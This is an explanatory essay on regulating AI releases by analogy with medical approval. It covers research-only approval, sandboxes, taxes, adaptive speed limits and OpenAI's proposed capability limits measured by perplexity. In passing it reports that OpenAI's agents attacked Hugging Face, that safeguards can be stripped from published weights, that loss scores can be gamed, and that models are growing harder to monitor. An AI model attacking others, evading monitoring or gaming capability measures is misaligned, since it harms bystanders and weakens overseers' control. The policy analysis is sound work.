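Officials may even reject a treatment that they expect to be cost-effective if a study is not worth its cost, the answer will emerge over time anyway, and approval would commit money that nobody could recover. They may also approve a treatment that they expect to be poor in order to study it, because some rare side effects appear only in widespread use. In the running example at a 25% chance of harm, a period of use loses 2.5, but approval with research is worth 4 if people can learn only through use and can withdraw the technology freely.

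Holding a treatment back also gives its manufacturer a reason to produce evidence. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) describes the manufacturer's options, which are to charge a higher price but sell only to patients in studies, to cut the price to win approval, or to do the research before launch.

Approval with research gives the manufacturer less incentive to do the study, because it is already selling the product. The same report found that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues this guidance in England, had no credible way to enforce such a condition, since it seemed unethical to take a treatment away from patients merely because nobody had done the promised study. The report suggests contracts with enforceable penalties. A government that lets an AI company release a model in return for research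 would need something similar, especially if the model becomes popular.

### A hosted model and the same model with published weights

The answers to the seven questions can differ for the same AI model, depending on how its developer releases it. The table uses the model values from the running example and assumes that a company can withdraw a hosted model freely and that nobody can recall published weights.

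| Question | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Worthwhile on present estimates? | Yes, 2.5 a period | Yes, 2.5 a period |
| 2. Costs that nobody can recover? | None in the example, some in practice | Yes, the whole release is permanent |
| 3. Does research look worthwhile? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is research possible after release? | Yes, and the company can monitor use | Partly, because nobody can observe most copies |
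| 5. Will time settle other questions? | Yes, and the company can respond | Yes, but only a delay lets people respond |
| 6. Is the research worth its cost of 1? | Yes, it is worth 6 | Yes before publication, no afterwards |
| 7. Is release now better than waiting? | Yes, 10 against 7.5 | No, 5 against 7.5 |
| Decision | Approve with research | Only in research |

Publishing a model's weights helps some kinds of research because anyone can then examine the model's internals, whereas outsiders studying a hosted model can see only what its owner allows. But a company could instead give the weights to selected researchers under a contract that forbids sharing them, which would be close to allowing the model only in research.

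A company could also host the model first and publish the weights later if the research finds no harm. Suppose publication adds a benefit of e in each period. Publishing at once is then worth 5 + 2e, and hosting first is worth 10 + 0.85e. Publishing at once is better only if e is above about 4.3, which is nearly half the benefit of the model.

These results depend on giving both versions the same 15% chance of harm. Publishing the weights could raise that chance, since people who have them can remove the model's safeguards. And if the harm would outlast the model, the answer to question 2 would be nearly the same for both versions.

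### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Restricting a model to research does not ensure that the public is safe from it, because an AI test can harm people who didn't know about it, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. A clinical trial, by contrast, mostly endangers people who have agreed to take part.

Price also matters differently for drugs and AI. A health service that pays less for a drug has more money for other patients, so a discount can turn a bad purchase into a good one. If an AI company cuts its price, its customers gain what the company loses, and any damage to other people stays the same. Even in medicine, Claxton and colleagues point out, a free treatment may still not deserve approval if it could do enough harm.

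Health economists can also compare most treatments in a common unit, years of healthy life, but nobody has an accepted unit for comparing faster drug discovery with job losses or cyberattacks. And a health service can enforce its decision by not paying for a treatment, whereas a government would usually need a law to stop a company selling an AI model.

### Test first, then release or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy for AI. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the product to a certain number of users, which is called a regulatory sandbox. It then reviews the test results and either allows full release or orders the company to withdraw the product.

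Sandboxes are common in finance. Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German authorities use similar programmes for self-driving cars, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes.

The policy requires a test only when the expected harm from immediate release is greater than the benefit. In the running example, if the chance of harm is 15%, the regulator would let everyone use the technology immediately and withdraw it later if necessary.

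Economists often prefer a simpler remedy, a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that a company does to others. It has the same purpose as the liability that Gans prefers. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the tax works perfectly if the company and the regulator agree about the risks, but it fails if the company is more optimistic, because the company then expects to pay less tax.

The running example can show how this happens. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 40%, so that a period of full use loses 10 on average. A conclusive answer before the second period would be worth 6. Suppose also that a release to a share x of the population has a √x chance of giving that answer, which is one case of the formula these economists use. The release is worth

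6√x − 10x,

which is highest when x is 9%. There is then a 30% chance of an answer, and the test is worth 0.9.

If the company receives all the benefits and pays for all the damage, how widely it releases the product depends on its own estimate of the risk, as the table shows. The extra charge in the third column is proportional to the number of users and is 6.7 for a full period of use.

| Company's estimate of the chance of harm | Pays for damage | Pays for damage and an extra charge | Pays for damage and faces a cap of 9% |
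|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% | 49% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 100% | 36% | 9% |

A single charge gives the right result only for a company with one particular estimate. The regulator could set a different charge for each company if it knew what each one believed, but optimistic companies would face higher charges, so they would pretend to be worried. A cap has the same effect whatever the company believes. A tax that took all revenue from use above 9% would also work, but it would in effect be a cap.

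Taxes, like liability, deter less when the damage is more than a company could pay. If an AI product manipulates users into choices that are bad for them, they will pay more for it than it is worth to them, which encourages the company to release it too widely.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, however, so the value of the cap depends on how accurate the regulator's estimate is. If the company in the table is right that the chance of harm is 30%, the best test would cover 49% of people and be worth about 2.5, and a cap of 9% would reduce that to about 1.7. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making companies pay for damage afterwards works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks. They see the American reliance on lawsuits as suited to those conditions, and Europe's bans and sandboxes as suited to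 serious disagreement.

Their policy also changes when nobody can reverse a release. They treat this as a case in which the second period doesn't count, so the regulator permits products it expects to be beneficial and forbids the rest. This is too simple for published model weights because it leaves out what people could learn by waiting, which is the subject of Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In the running example at 15%, the rule would permit a release worth 5 when waiting for a conclusive study is worth 8.5.

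### A limit that moves with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of learning by waiting and by scaling up, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Some harms may emerge only with both time and scale, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for several years.

The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it receives a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also have private information about the technology, while the regulator sees only the public evidence.

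Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only the public evidence, and it sets that level as the company's cap. The company may go more slowly. Good news raises the cap for the next period. Bad news can stop the cap from rising but cannot lower it, because in the model nobody can undo what the company has already done.

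In the irreversible example at 15%, the best first step was 58% of full deployment when study had a 30% chance of exposing a harm and use could also expose it. The regulator would therefore set the cap at 58% in the first period. In the second period, it would lift the cap if nobody had found harm and keep it at 58% otherwise. A company that always deployed up to the cap would give society 5.7, the same as the regulator could have achieved by itself.

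A company that knows more can improve on this. If its private tests expose half of all harmful technologies and it deploys none of those, society gets about 9.6. When the tests find nothing, the company might want to deploy everything at once, but the cap prevents it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about such limits. The first is that no other policy, including any tax, guarantees a better worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns and however much it likes to gamble. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can beat the regulator's own best plan. The harder part of the proof is to show that private information never makes the result worse. A company that stays below the cap does so because it has had bad news or wants to wait for more information. Society has more to fear from a gamble, so it gains at least as much from that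 restraint as the company does, measured on the same scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem proves that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. Other rules with the same guarantee combine the same cap with charges that push the company towards it. The regulator would later want to drop those charges, because society is usually better off when a company stops short of the cap. Such changes matter because a company that expects them may adjust its behaviour now to influence them.

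The regulator must estimate the chance of harm, the benefits and damage at every scale, and roughly how quickly use and time will produce evidence. It must also be able to measure how widely the technology is deployed and stop the company at the cap. It does not need to know what the company knows or exactly what the company wants.

The guarantee may not hold if the regulator's own figures are wrong. If the true chance of harm were 5% instead of 15%, immediate full deployment would be worth 15, and a first-period cap of 58% would give up about 2.5 of that. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

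In June 2026 they also wrote that the 2023 letter asking for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. The evidence changed the following month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A fixed rule set in June would not have changed in response, while an adaptive limit might have stopped rising.

Slower scaling can also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become harmless at a rate that may fall as scale increases. This gives the regulator a second reason for a low cap, and both theorems still hold.

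### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed making further AI advances conditional on safer technology. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

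| Policy | What it limits | When the limit loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Only in research | Use outside a study | When the study gives a good enough result |
| Two-stage sandbox | The number of users | When a test shows that wider use is worthwhile |
| Adaptive speed limit | The scale of development or use | As public evidence improves |
| Capability limit | How capable a company's models are | When the company shows sufficient safeguards |

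A capability limit takes effect before release, so unlike a cap on users, it could reduce the danger from building and testing a system. It also requires the company to justify continuing, whereas under an adaptive speed limit, a long period without bad news could be enough to raise the cap.

But the proposal lacks most of what a working rule needs. Constantin notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that did not. In a short commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That complaint is fair as long as companies can move the thresholds themselves, but it would be much weaker if they named a threshold in advance and let outsiders judge the safeguards.

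### What perplexity leaves out

Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it on 22 November and published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes Pachocki's admission that competitors can see from the scores where OpenAI stands.

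Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with methods such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI calculates perplexity after pretraining, on private code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, models were starting to solve open mathematical problems.

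If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the earlier model's uncertainty about the next fragment of code was roughly equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. The difference looks small for such a large change in ability, so a limit on this scale would have to be precise. The scale also doesn't include people, although the limits are supposed to be relative to them.

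Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. Scores also can't be compared between companies, because each tests its models on its own code.

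Kaplan's main worry is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models show how much reinforcement learning after pretraining can add. The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

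In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do. Companies would also presumably put more effort into later training if pretraining were closed to them.

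Halving the speed could still help, because it would give researchers about twice as long to study models at each level of capability. But the guarantee that Koh and Sanguanmoo prove would not apply, since it assumes that the company cannot get past the cap by scaling up something the regulator does not measure. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this because, by Kaplan's account, it would combine loss with other measurements. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, who could check both the scores and the later training.

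Pachocki, Altman and Brockman would all base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. Researchers can already study this. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that companies may already be close to the threshold, though they have not yet set it.
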